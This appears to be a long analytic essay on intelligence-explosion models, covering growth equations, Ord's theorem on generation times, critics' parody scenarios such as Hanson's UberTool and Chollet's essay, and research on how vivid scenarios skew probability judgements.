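
| Equation for $dA/dt$ | First four doublings | Ten doublings | A thousand doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $kA$ | 12, 12, 12, 12 months | 10 years | 1,000 years |
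| $kA \log A$ | 12, 6, 4, 3 months | 2.9 years | 7.5 years |
| $kA^2$ | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months | just under 2 years | just under 2 years |

The general test is to add up the time that growth spends at each level. If capability rises at a rate $f(A)$, a small gain $dA$ takes a time $dA/f(A)$, so the whole climb from the starting level $A_0$ to infinity takes

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

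When this integral is finite, capability has a singularity, which here means only that the curve has a vertical asymptote, and Ord calls the growth singular. For $A \log A$, the integral is infinite and growth is doubly exponential, meaning an exponential of an exponential.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had already found this gap using slightly different formulas. Multiplying $A$ by one plus its logarithm removed the singularity, and squaring that factor brought it back. The futurist Ray Kurzweil also preferred $A \log A$. According to Ord, Kurzweil thought the long-run data showed doubly exponential growth and didn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

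Kurzweil's second reason is weaker than it looks. A finite world has no room for a thousand doublings either, and the $A \log A$ process in the table completes them in seven and a half years. Every growth curve here must eventually fail, so an impossible final stretch isn't enough to reject a model. Ord makes a similar comparison with ordinary exponentials, which often describe the early part of a process well even though it later levels off. A curve with a singularity could likewise be accurate for most of an intelligence explosion.

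A better reason would be a mechanism that produces the logarithm, and Ord suggests one. Each AI researcher's contribution might rise slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they benefit slightly from one another's work. This is plausible, but even a mild tendency for discoveries to get harder would cancel the effect. If improvement were continuous, growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity would remain a narrow special case.

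It does affect what counts as an explosion, however. Tadepalli's test requires each doubling of $A$, however long it takes, to raise the growth rate by a percentage that never sinks towards zero. With $A \log A$, each doubling adds the same fixed amount to the growth rate. After ten doublings, one more raises it by about 10 per cent, and after a thousand, by about 0.1 per cent. The process therefore fails the test despite making a thousand doublings in under eight years, so failing doesn't show that people would have time to react. To pass, $dA/dt$ must eventually exceed $kA^p$ for some $p$ above 1, which in a continuous model always produces a singularity.

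### Why steps make a difference

The equations so far assume that every improvement in AI immediately helps to produce the next one, but real feedback takes time to go around the loop. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough that the rise can be treated as continuous. But when the loop includes training a new model, a step can last months.

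Let $A_n$ be the AI's capability after $n$ rounds. Then

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

If $f(A) = A^2$ and capability starts at 2, the continuous version reaches infinity after half a unit of time, before even one round of length 1 has finished. In the version with discrete rounds, capability goes from 2 to 6, then to 42, 1,806 and more than three million. This growth is extremely fast, but capability is still finite after every round. The same is true for any choice of $f$, because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

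A singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds before some date. If $T_n$ is the generation time of round $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ is the gain it brings, Ord's theorem is that capability becomes infinite on a finite date if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds have ended by any given date, so capability is still finite. If the gains have a finite sum, capability never rises by more than that sum, however many rounds there are. If the times have a finite sum and the gains don't, all the rounds end by some date, and capability passes every finite level by then.

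Each condition is either met or not, and greatly exceeding one can't make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two processes. In the first, the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and there is no singularity even though each round multiplies $A$ by $2^A$. The second does have a singularity, even though round $n$ adds only $1/n$ to $A$, because its round times shrink very slightly faster, as $1/n^{1.01}$.

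Suppose both processes start at a capability of 1 and the first round takes a year. After just over two years, the process without a singularity has reached a number with 620 digits, while the one with a singularity has reached about 3. The latter gets to about 70 after fifty years and doesn't become infinite until after a century. Whether growth has a singularity can therefore be a very poor guide to how fast it is in the first few years.

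The theorem also shows why the more familiar doubling time can't replace generation time. Suppose a company releases a new model every six months, and the successive gains are twofold, fourfold, 16-fold and 256-fold. The average doubling time within each round falls from six months to three months, then to six weeks and about three weeks. It seems to be heading for zero, as it would before a singularity, but capability can't become infinite on any date because the company still releases only two models a year.

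Most people would find those releases frightening anyway. When generations take a long time and the gains keep growing, progress comes in larger jumps, and the 256-fold jump would skip every level of power in between. Ord warns that larger jumps between models would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by AI of intermediate power.

### Putting a floor under the loop

Suppose that no round in the tidy version of Solomonoff's loop can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months. The fifth would have taken six weeks, but it now takes three months, and so does every later one. After 3.75 years, growth is therefore exponential at four doublings a year, a 16-fold yearly rise, and it doesn't become infinite at the end of year four.

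Even so, by the end of the sixth year computers are about 8,000 times as fast as at the start, compared with eight times at the old pace. The gap between competitors would also widen, because a company three months behind the leader would have computers half as fast as the leader's, rather than about 8 per cent slower as at the old pace.

A floor of any length removes the singularity, but what the world would then look like depends almost entirely on the length.

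| Shortest possible round | When the loop settles | Doublings a year | Yearly rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | After 3 years | 1 | 2-fold |
| Three months | After 3.75 years | 4 | 16-fold |
| One month | After 3.9 years | 12 | 4,096-fold |
| One week | After 3.97 years | 52 | Over a quadrillion-fold |

If each round of improvement takes at least a year, governments might be able to keep up with the acceleration. If the minimum is a week, the process would run into some other limit almost at once, and the lack of a singularity would not be reassuring. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would deliver ten years of progress in one.

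The loop assumes that everything in a round depends on how fast the researchers think, so that doubling their speed halves the round. If an eighth of the original two years goes to something else, such as waiting for equipment, those three months stay fixed and only the other 21 shrink. Successive rounds then take 24, 13.5, 8.25 and about 5.6 months, getting ever closer to three.

Someone working with $dA/dt = kA^p$ could easily overlook this, because the equation has no term for the length of a round and in effect sets it to zero. Writing the loop as a list of rounds makes the missing quantity visible, and turning one of Dennett's knobs, the minimum length, removes the infinite ending. The thought experiment corrects the model without any new data, but it doesn't refute the model altogether. The continuous version and the version with a three-month floor agree closely for most of the first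 four years, and both show a dramatic speed-up.

The rest of the set-up does well on the five checks, at least for a thought experiment from 1985. It changes only the speed of the researchers, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic behind its conclusion. The problem is its background conditions, and Yudkowsky's 2008 version improves on it by stating the most implausible of them, that factories, robots and customers all speed up together.

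### How short a round could be

The arithmetic doesn't determine how short a round of improvement can get. Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short, and he compares improvement loops of very different lengths. An AI can redesign its own scaffold (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools) in seconds, while improving pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a model, takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades.

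The quickest loops probably produce the smallest total gains. An AI that keeps rewriting its scaffold around the same model should soon run out of useful changes. A large and lasting gain would also need the slower loops, each of which includes some work that can't be done in less than a minimum amount of time. This is an engineering judgement, not a result of the theorem, but it seems right. If it is, the useful question is whether the slower loops could shrink to weeks or would stay at months.

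Training is the hardest case to judge because companies partly choose how long it takes. A company that doubles the efficiency of its algorithms can train the same model in half the time or a better model in the same time. If it chooses the better model, the generation time doesn't fall. Eth and Davidson's suggestion that better algorithms could keep shortening training runs therefore depends on what companies want as well as on what is technically possible. A company in a close race might prefer many quick rounds, or it might decide that one much better model is worth the wait.

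Real AI development also has several feedback loops, which run at different speeds. Engineers can adopt a better coding tool while a training run that began months earlier is still going. Ord accepts that some feedback loops have no clear generations, so a single generation time is a simplification. A fast loop that kept producing moderate gains could matter more than a slow one that occasionally produced large gains.

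If the floor exists and each round at the floor multiplies capability by a constant factor, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through four phases. At first, human research produces exponential growth at the familiar pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off. If each round at the floor adds a constant amount instead, growth in the third phase is linear.

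A forecaster who saw only the second phase could fit it, perhaps very closely, with a curve that has a singularity. The prediction would fail as soon as the rounds stopped getting shorter, but that wouldn't mean the danger had passed, because the fastest growth comes afterward.

The ceiling could be much lower than people tend to imagine. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn some facts about the world, and it couldn't predict every chaotic system. Progress might stop long before that point, either because silicon chips or neural networks can't perform any better or because there is too little training data about some kinds of work. Ord also considers that an explosion might stall because of some limitation in the AI that started it. Different explosions could then end at different levels. None of these models supports the assumption that every explosion ends in near-omniscience.

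### What the growth is measured in

All of this relies on measuring capability as a number, and people can choose the scale in many ways. The same AI systems, plotted against the same dates, can show doubly exponential growth on one scale, exponential growth on the logarithm of that scale, and linear growth on the logarithm of the logarithm. Whether AI progress is "faster than exponential" therefore depends partly on the choice of scale, which researchers rarely defend.

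This change of scale does not remove a singularity, because if a quantity goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. Ord shows that the test for a singularity gives the same answer on any two scales as long as neither can grow without limit while the other stays bounded.

Some pairs of scales don't meet that condition. Suppose an AI's average working time between mistakes rises from ten hours to a hundred and then to a thousand. Its success rate on tasks that take it an hour rises from about 90 per cent to 99 and then to 99.9. If the time between mistakes became infinite, the success rate on those tasks would be 100 per cent, which would be impressive but wouldn't make the AI a superintelligence.

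Ord thinks that METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, has this property. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Even an infinite time horizon would show only that the AI no longer fails at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. The AI might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity, and another system might do the same work with far less compute. A longer time horizon also doesn't by itself shorten the next round of research.

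No finite stretch of data can establish whether growth has a singularity, whatever scale is used to measure progress, because a singularity depends on the entire future of the process. For example, a first doubling that takes 12 months and a second that takes six fit both of the accelerating curves in the earlier table. The curves first differ at the third doubling, by a month, and measurements of AI capability are rarely that precise. Ord accepts that signs of increasing returns are evidence for an explosion, but thinks they need support from other evidence, especially about how quickly the generation time is falling and how far it can fall. He suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report how long their rounds of improvement now take, both for pretraining and for the later training in which models practise on problems with checkable answers.

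## Scenarios written to refute the explosion

Critics of the intelligence explosion have imagined their own cases, most of which copy the argument for an explosion but replace the AI with something familiar that plainly doesn't undergo one, such as a tool company or a brain surgeon. The economist Robin Hanson wrote the best-known of these in November 2008, at the start of a long debate with Yudkowsky. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" means very rapid self-improvement by an AI.

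### UberTool

Hanson asks readers to imagine that they are venture capitalists considering a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of improvement. It may sell a few minor patents but will keep the main advances for its own toolmakers. By the time it comes into the open, its costs will be so low that it can dominate most industries and more or less take over the world. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

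Few people would invest in UberTool. But if the tools are parts of an AI's software and the AI makes them itself, the same plan describes the scenario that worried Yudkowsky, in which one AI improves itself until it overtakes everyone else. Hanson asks why that scenario would be reasonable if UberTool's plan isn't.

Hanson also gives the real example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would make people better at building tools. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Few people had understood computers so well so early, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools don't seem to have made the team unusually productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson thinks this is because a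 good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

UberTool is mainly an argument against the returns premise, that each improvement leads to enough further improvement. It is also an argument against the claim that one small group would leave the rest of the world behind, which a fast takeoff doesn't require. Hanson thinks that bursts of mutual improvement have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy on up to three occasions, so his argument is consistent with an explosion spread across the whole economy.

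### When a parody refutes an argument

Let $F(x)$ mean that $x$ improves its own means of improvement, and $E(x)$ that $x$ explodes. If $a$ is an AI that does AI research, the crudest argument for an explosion is

$$\forall x\,[F(x) \Rightarrow E(x)], \quad F(a) \quad \therefore \quad E(a)$$

Engelbart's team also improved its own means of improvement but had no explosion in growth, so the general rule that such self-improvement leads to an explosion is false. The UberTool scenario couldn't show this alone, because UberTool is imaginary and readers can only expect it to fail.

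There are many other counterexamples. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) uses the term "weak recursion" for a technology that is a key input into its own production, as iron tools are in making iron.

Someone who believes in the explosion can respond by adding a condition, $G$:

$$\forall x\,[F(x) \land G(x) \Rightarrow E(x)]$$

$G$ can save the argument only if it is true of AI, false of Engelbart's team, and a reason to expect a different outcome. People must also be able to check whether $G$ holds without waiting to see whether an explosion happens. "Feedback strong enough to cause an explosion" would be useless as a condition because it makes the rule true by definition.

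A parody therefore refutes an argument only if it has the same form as the argument and does not differ from it in any relevant way. Schrenk's ice cream argument copies the form of Galileo's but does not refute it, because averaging makes more sense for speeds than for desserts. Which differences are relevant depends on the question. In one of Hanson's examples, a hammer and a mask may have similar texture and colour. This similarity matters to someone choosing wall decorations but not to someone packing a tool kit.

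A successful parody also refutes only the claim it copies. One self-improving system whose progress stalls is enough to refute the claim that self-improvement always leads to an explosion, but no number of such systems would refute the claim that it could. To refute this weaker claim, a critic needs a reason that covers every possible case, and a defender could answer it with a single counterexample.

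This matters because recent warnings mostly make the weaker claim. Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic said that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said much the same. Such claims are hard to refute, partly because they would be true even if the chance of an explosion were 1 per cent.

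### Why Engelbart didn't take over the world

Yudkowsky chooses the strength of the feedback as $G$. He defines $k$, by analogy with neutrons in a reactor, as the average number of further improvements each improvement leads to, and argues that Engelbart's $k$ was far below 1.

His main reason is that Engelbart's tools helped with the visible parts of intellectual work and left the hard parts, such as thinking of good arguments, to the brain. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing goes into dealing with the typewriter, a tool that he expected to make writers 20 per cent more productive would make them only 2 per cent more productive.

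The team was also tiny. Suppose its tools make it 50 per cent more productive, and this leads to further gains of 10 per cent and then 1 per cent. The team ends up about two-thirds more productive. If the outside world has a thousand times as many people working on the same problems, the team produces about a six-hundredth as much as they do. Most of the advances it uses will come from elsewhere, and it can't speed those up. If a company makes 1 per cent of the advances it relies on, a 50 per cent rise in its own productivity increases the total by only half a per cent.

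Hanson suspected that "recursive" had no clear meaning here. Many innovations make other innovations easier, and he asked why only changes to the mind should be called recursive. He also asked where to draw the line between a tremendous effect and a merely fractional one.

Yudkowsky answered with a story about a friend who earns $100,000 a year, buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. Past earnings have raised future earnings, but only once. If the friend reinvested the payments, the gains would compound. To tell which is happening, one could give the friend another $10,000 and see whether the rate of earning goes up afterwards. Yudkowsky applied the same test to chips when he asked about Intel's engineers and their computers from the future.

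This means people could check $G$ before any explosion, so the reply isn't circular, but there is little evidence for it. Yudkowsky admitted that he was reading heavily between the lines of a single paper by Engelbart. Hanson doubted Yudkowsky's suggestion that computers gave people only a 10 per cent advantage, even at making better computer tools. Hanson's question about where the line falls was also a good one. The returns parameter, $r$, now provides an answer in principle, but nobody in 2008 had an estimate of it for AI.

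Yudkowsky never claimed that self-improvement always leads to an intelligence explosion. He offered Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, as a better counterexample than Engelbart. Eurisko could modify its own rules of thumb, including its rules for modifying rules, and it became champion of a war game without having played a human before. Then its progress stalled, and Lenat couldn't get it to improve any further.

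### Theories that nobody has tested nearby

Hanson replied by objecting to the kind of reasoning Yudkowsky used to explain such failures. New theories are very easy to invent, he argued, so people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones: "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." If an astronomer proposes that a new kind of matter fills the voids in the distant universe, for example, we should ask where we could find or make some of it nearby. Hanson preferred the economics of growth to Yudkowsky's new vocabulary of recursion and optimization because hundreds of researchers had spent decades comparing growth economics with data.

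Yudkowsky replied that familiar data usually fit more than one theory. For example, some growth economists supposed that new ideas come from combining old ones three at a time. A hundred ideas would give 161,700 combinations, far more than anyone can explore. But the growth figures test only the conclusion that there are more ideas than people to explore them, and any other theory with that conclusion fits equally well. Hanson's own model of an economy with machine workers had a similar weakness. It used a standard equation but made no allowance for workers who think faster than humans, which was the point in dispute.

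He also asked how anyone could have predicted the effects of human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some imaginable observers wouldn't have had enough evidence to predict them well.

Hanson's rule is a sensible guide to how confident we should be, and it counts against anyone who was sure of an explosion in 2008. But an untested theory can still be true, so the rule can't show that an explosion is impossible.

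In another parody, this one about confidence, Hanson responded to Yudkowsky's argument that self-improving AI would either stay too slow to matter or go too fast for people to follow, because a pace in between would require a coincidence. Hanson imagined a business that examines many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all of them give either very slow or very fast growth. Slow growth would lose most of a million-dollar investment and fast growth would earn billions, so the investment looks excellent even if the chance of fast growth is only 0.1 per cent. Investors should ignore this calculation, because very few million-dollar investments have ever earned billions.

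The parody works as an objection to treating the number of models with fast growth as evidence that fast growth is likely. Its weakness is that investors know how often start-ups succeed, but there is no comparable record for automated AI research.

In another parody, Hanson compared minds to cities. Both have many parts that depend on one another, so he expected both to improve gradually and doubted that a single grand theory could transform either. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections with short replies, answers that an explosion doesn't need one grand theory, because an AI could make dozens or thousands of separate improvements. That is correct, but each improvement then has to be quick to find and test, and Hanson meant his comparison to raise doubts about whether it would be.

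Near the end of the debate, Hanson estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required an AI's total capacity to grow by twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, which would mean doubling every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky replied that he expected some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, then a gain of between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it mastered nanotechnology, and that a foom lasting two years would be enough for his argument. UberTool seems absurd partly because the company is small and takes over suddenly. It would seem much less absurd if the company had thousands of staff and took several years.

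### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

In the 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued more generally that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, an upbringing and a culture. Improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt alone doesn't raise a factory's output. He imagined a human brain in an octopus's body and suggested it might not survive more than a few days. He also thought an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body among us, would probably achieve no more than a clever person does, since people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world.

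Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. His best question was why the same argument doesn't prove that humans can't greatly outperform chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies and surroundings, and no chimpanzee genius has built a rocket. Chollet's argument requires a limit that applies to every mind, so one exception is enough to refute it.

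Yudkowsky also argued that we can learn little about what is possible from the differences between people, because Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than anyone else's. He accepted that any mind needs some experience to learn a new task, but not necessarily decades of it. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and far surpassed what human players had learned over their whole history. This is weaker evidence about AI research than it seems, because a program can generate unlimited experience of Go by playing itself, while a researcher often has to wait for an experiment.

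Chollet's other argument is harder to answer. He pointed out that science already improves itself, by producing computers and other tools that speed up science, yet it hasn't exploded. In an interview clip, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he says that science uses exponentially more people and money to produce only linear progress. He cites work by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries, and the ratings were roughly flat over time in physics, biology and medicine. He compares self-improvement to a device whose engine pushes harder the more it accelerates. In air, friction will still hold the device to some top speed.

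Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, and blamed bureaucracy for this without giving evidence. He also pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially, which Chollet had said self-improving systems don't do in practice. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, but thought that science had been accelerating precisely because it uses its own results.

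Even if Chollet is right about the flat lines, they are weaker evidence than they seem. A panel of experts who rated every doubling of chip capacity as equally significant would have reported steady progress between 1971 and 2014, even though capacity grew about two-millionfold. Chollet also suggests that the scientific community adjusts its spending to keep progress linear, since that is what people expect. If so, the record reflects those spending choices and is weak evidence of what would happen if the number of researchers suddenly surged.

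Scientific discoveries, like advances under Moore's law, add researchers only slowly and indirectly, whereas a more efficient AI would add to the research workforce as soon as a company could run more copies of it. This difference is already part of the automation premise, so it wasn't invented to save the argument.

Chollet's argument, which concerns both returns and bottlenecks, refutes the claim that self-improvement always explodes, and its warning about friction is sound. *Lossy self-improvement* makes a similar argument about current AI, but accepts that models will become central to building their successors. However, friction only limits the speed of self-improvement, and that limit might still be very high. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster, and guessed that bottlenecks might reduce the gain to fiftyfold. Chollet says in the interview that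 his view is an intuition and that he isn't trying to prove anything, which describes his argument more fairly than the word "impossibility" in his essay's title.

### Chiang on compilers and geniuses

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave two simpler cases in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay. One is the compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into machine instructions. A compiler that is good at making programs run faster can compile itself and so make itself faster, but this has never started an explosion.

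Yudkowsky had used the same example in 2008 and explained why it levels off. Normally a compiler does all it can in one pass, and a second pass changes nothing. But suppose it runs out of time before it has tried everything. If the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster, it can do 20 per cent more in the same time on the next pass, so the total gain rises to 24 per cent, then to 24.8 per cent, and so on:

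$$20\% \times (1 + 0.2 + 0.2^2 + \dots) = \frac{20\%}{1 - 0.2} = 25\%$$

More generally, a first gain of $g$ leads to a total gain of $g/(1-k)$ if $k$ is below 1. With $k$ at 0.9, the same first pass would eventually make the compiler three times as fast. With $k$ at 1 or above, the total gain would have no limit.

So the arithmetic of the compiler example refutes the claim that self-improvement always explodes. It doesn't refute the weaker claim, because a compiler has to preserve what a program does. It can make its current method of compiling run faster, but it can't find a better one. AI researchers look for better methods all the time, and an AI that replaced them would too.

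Chiang's other case is that no person has ever made themselves a genius. Clever people don't know how to raise their own intelligence, so he sees no reason to think that a clever AI would. This attacks the automation premise. The best answer is that an AI that could do the jobs of human AI researchers could build a better successor without knowing how to raise its own intelligence. Those researchers have repeatedly built systems that outperform the previous ones, although they can't redesign their own brains and only partly understand the systems they train. Whether AI can do their jobs is a serious question, but people's failure to become geniuses doesn't help to answer it.

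Chiang accepted that civilization as a whole improves itself, through inventions such as better notation for numbers. That brings his view close to Chollet's.

### Billions of humans and one brain surgeon

In the 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch saw no reason to treat AI as fundamentally unlike earlier technologies, because "we already have billions of humans." By this argument, if general intelligence were enough to cause an explosion, humans would already have caused one.

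*Criticisms of intelligence explosion* replies that digital minds have advantages in speed, copying and coordination. Copying is probably the most important. Training a human AI researcher takes years, but a company with enough chips can run another copy of a model immediately. Deutsch's remark refutes the idea that general intelligence must explode merely because it exists, but few people hold that idea. Humans are also an awkward example for him. Yudkowsky notes that humanity's rise has been a kind of foom compared with the rest of life on Earth, and only seems slow to us because we are part of it.

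In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave comic counterexamples to the idea that the more intelligent side always gets its way. He suggested that Stephen Hawking would have had trouble getting an unwilling cat into a carrier, and he cited the Australian soldiers with machine guns who failed to defeat the emus in the 1930s. These examples do refute that idea, but they have nothing to do with how fast AI can improve AI. Cegłowski also described a brilliant roommate who preferred to lie around doing nothing, and suggested that a brilliant AI might not bother to improve itself either. But AI companies can assign the research to their models, so they don't depend on the models' ambition.

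Another joke is much closer to the argument for an explosion and has the same form as Good's version. Cegłowski pointed out that he couldn't find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat this until he became the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived. The comparison is partly fair, because nobody can point to the part of a language model that is good at AI research either. But a company can copy a model, change the copy, test it and delete it if it is worse, whereas a surgeon has only one brain and a mistake could damage it permanently.

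Cegłowski also observed that human children need years of contact with the world before they can do much. Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer and brain researcher, made the same point seriously in a passage that appears in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, saying that intelligent machines would need time to train in each field. This objection concerns loop time, and it is the most useful of the group because training does take months. But training may not always take that long, and once a model has learned something, every copy has learned it.

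### The five checks applied to parodies

| Case | Premise it attacks | Unstated condition | Change that would alter the verdict | Source of the verdict | Claim it refutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UberTool and Engelbart's team | Returns | How much of the inventing the tools do | Tools that do most of the inventing | One historical failure | "Always" |
| Self-improving science | Returns, bottlenecks | What determines the number of scientists | Discoveries that quickly add scientists | Disputed measurements | "Always" |
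| Self-compiling compiler | Returns | What a compiler may change | A compiler that invents better methods | Arithmetic | "Always" |
| Self-made genius or brain surgeon | Automation | Nobody can copy a brain | A supply of spare brains | Common knowledge | Neither |
| Billions of humans | Returns | How long it takes to add people | Instant copies of trained adults | A hunch that AI is similar | Neither |

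The self-made genius and the brain surgeon refute neither claim because no self-improvement takes place in them, so they can't show how self-improvement ends. Only the compiler scenario isolates one variable well, since nothing except the compiler's speed changes between passes. Engelbart's team differed from an automated AI company in size, funding and suppliers as well as in the strength of its feedback, so its failure can't show which of these differences mattered.

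Anthropic is now a much closer counterpart to UberTool than Engelbart's team was. By its own account, its staff wrote the code themselves in its first years, later copied short snippets from chatbots, and then began using coding agents to write and edit whole files. Unlike UberTool, Anthropic sells its best tools to outsiders and buys its chips from other companies, so it can't keep all the gains or speed up everything it depends on. But its tools do some of the inventing, which Engelbart's never did, and it offers the kind of nearby test that Hanson wanted in 2008.

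## How vivid scenarios change beliefs

Most readers judge a story about AI by their overall impression of whether it could happen, without checking each premise. Added detail tends to make the story seem more plausible, but it also makes the story less probable, because there are more ways for it to be wrong.

### Why detail seems like evidence

One of the simplest rules in probability theory is that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

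$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called violations of this rule the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known example is Linda, an outspoken and very bright woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

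To test whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, Tversky and Kahneman added the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" for another 75 students, and 57 per cent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent made the mistake. But almost nobody made it when told only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, without the personality sketch. People seem to judge how well each description fits Linda and then report the fit as a probability.

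Adding a cause or motive can have the same effect. In another problem, students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into Mr P., an importer with a conviction for smuggling, by how probable they were. Some lists included the finding that he had killed an employee, and others included the finding that he had killed an employee to stop the employee talking to the police. The second version ranked higher on average, although it excludes all other reasons for the killing, such as revenge or self-defence. AI scenarios often include such motives. "The company automates its research because it fears a rival" is easier to believe than "the company automates its research", even though it is less likely to be true.

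Experience with forecasting doesn't seem to prevent the error. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Each saw either an outcome alone or the same outcome with a possible cause. A group of 245 students had answered similar questions that April.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who answered | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate with the cause |
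|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls 30 per cent | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Mentioning Poland more than tripled the forecasters' average estimate. No forecaster contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. Those who read about Poland also learned of a way for relations to collapse that the others may not have considered. At least one of the two averages must be wrong, but the data can't show whether the forecasters who didn't read about Poland guessed too low because they overlooked ways for relations to collapse, or those who did guessed too high because they could picture one so easily.

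Other researchers have reproduced the Linda result many times, and the dispute is mostly about what it means. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such errors disappear when the question is about frequencies. Collins reviews this debate in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that people make far fewer conjunction errors when they count cases. This suggests that readers of takeoff stories can partly avoid the error if, instead of asking whether a story is plausible, they imagine a hundred worlds in which AI takes over AI research and ask how many also contain the next event. Nobody can count such worlds, but imagining them makes it much harder to conclude that both events are more likely than the first alone.

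### Imagining an event and getting lost in a story

Detail may also work by making an event easier to imagine. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but it didn't change their predictions of the team's record.

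Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the event they had imagined, and this made no further difference. This is some evidence against the idea that stories persuade mainly by supplying causes. It also suggests that a scenario's footnotes and technical appendices may not be what persuades most readers.

No one appears to have directly replicated Carroll's experiments. Many Labs 3, a large replication project, repeated a related experiment from Tversky and Kahneman's *Availability* (1973), in which people judged how often certain letters appear in different positions in words. About 2,900 participants again overestimated how often the letters come first, probably because words are easier to recall by their first letter. This supports the idea that people mistake ease of recall for frequency, but it isn't evidence that imagining an election changes anyone's forecast.

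Szpunar and Schacter (2013) ran a closer test in *Get Real*. They had 30 students imagine 90 future encounters, each with a random combination of a person, a place and an object that the student knew. Some scenes were pleasant, some unpleasant and some neutral. On the last day of the experiment, the students imagined half the scenes once and the other half four times, then rated how plausible each was on a scale from 1 to 5. Repetition raised the average rating for unpleasant scenes from 2.27 to 2.77 and for pleasant ones from 2.47 to 2.81. Ratings for neutral scenes hardly changed.

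The unpleasant scenes had started out as the least plausible, and repetition brought them level with the neutral ones. A later experiment with 22 people, *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, also found that repetition increased plausibility, from 2.60 to 2.93. Both samples are small, and the imagined events, such as meeting a friend in a car park, were very different from an intelligence explosion. But if the effect carries over, it should be strongest in the people who write frightening scenarios, because they return to them most often.

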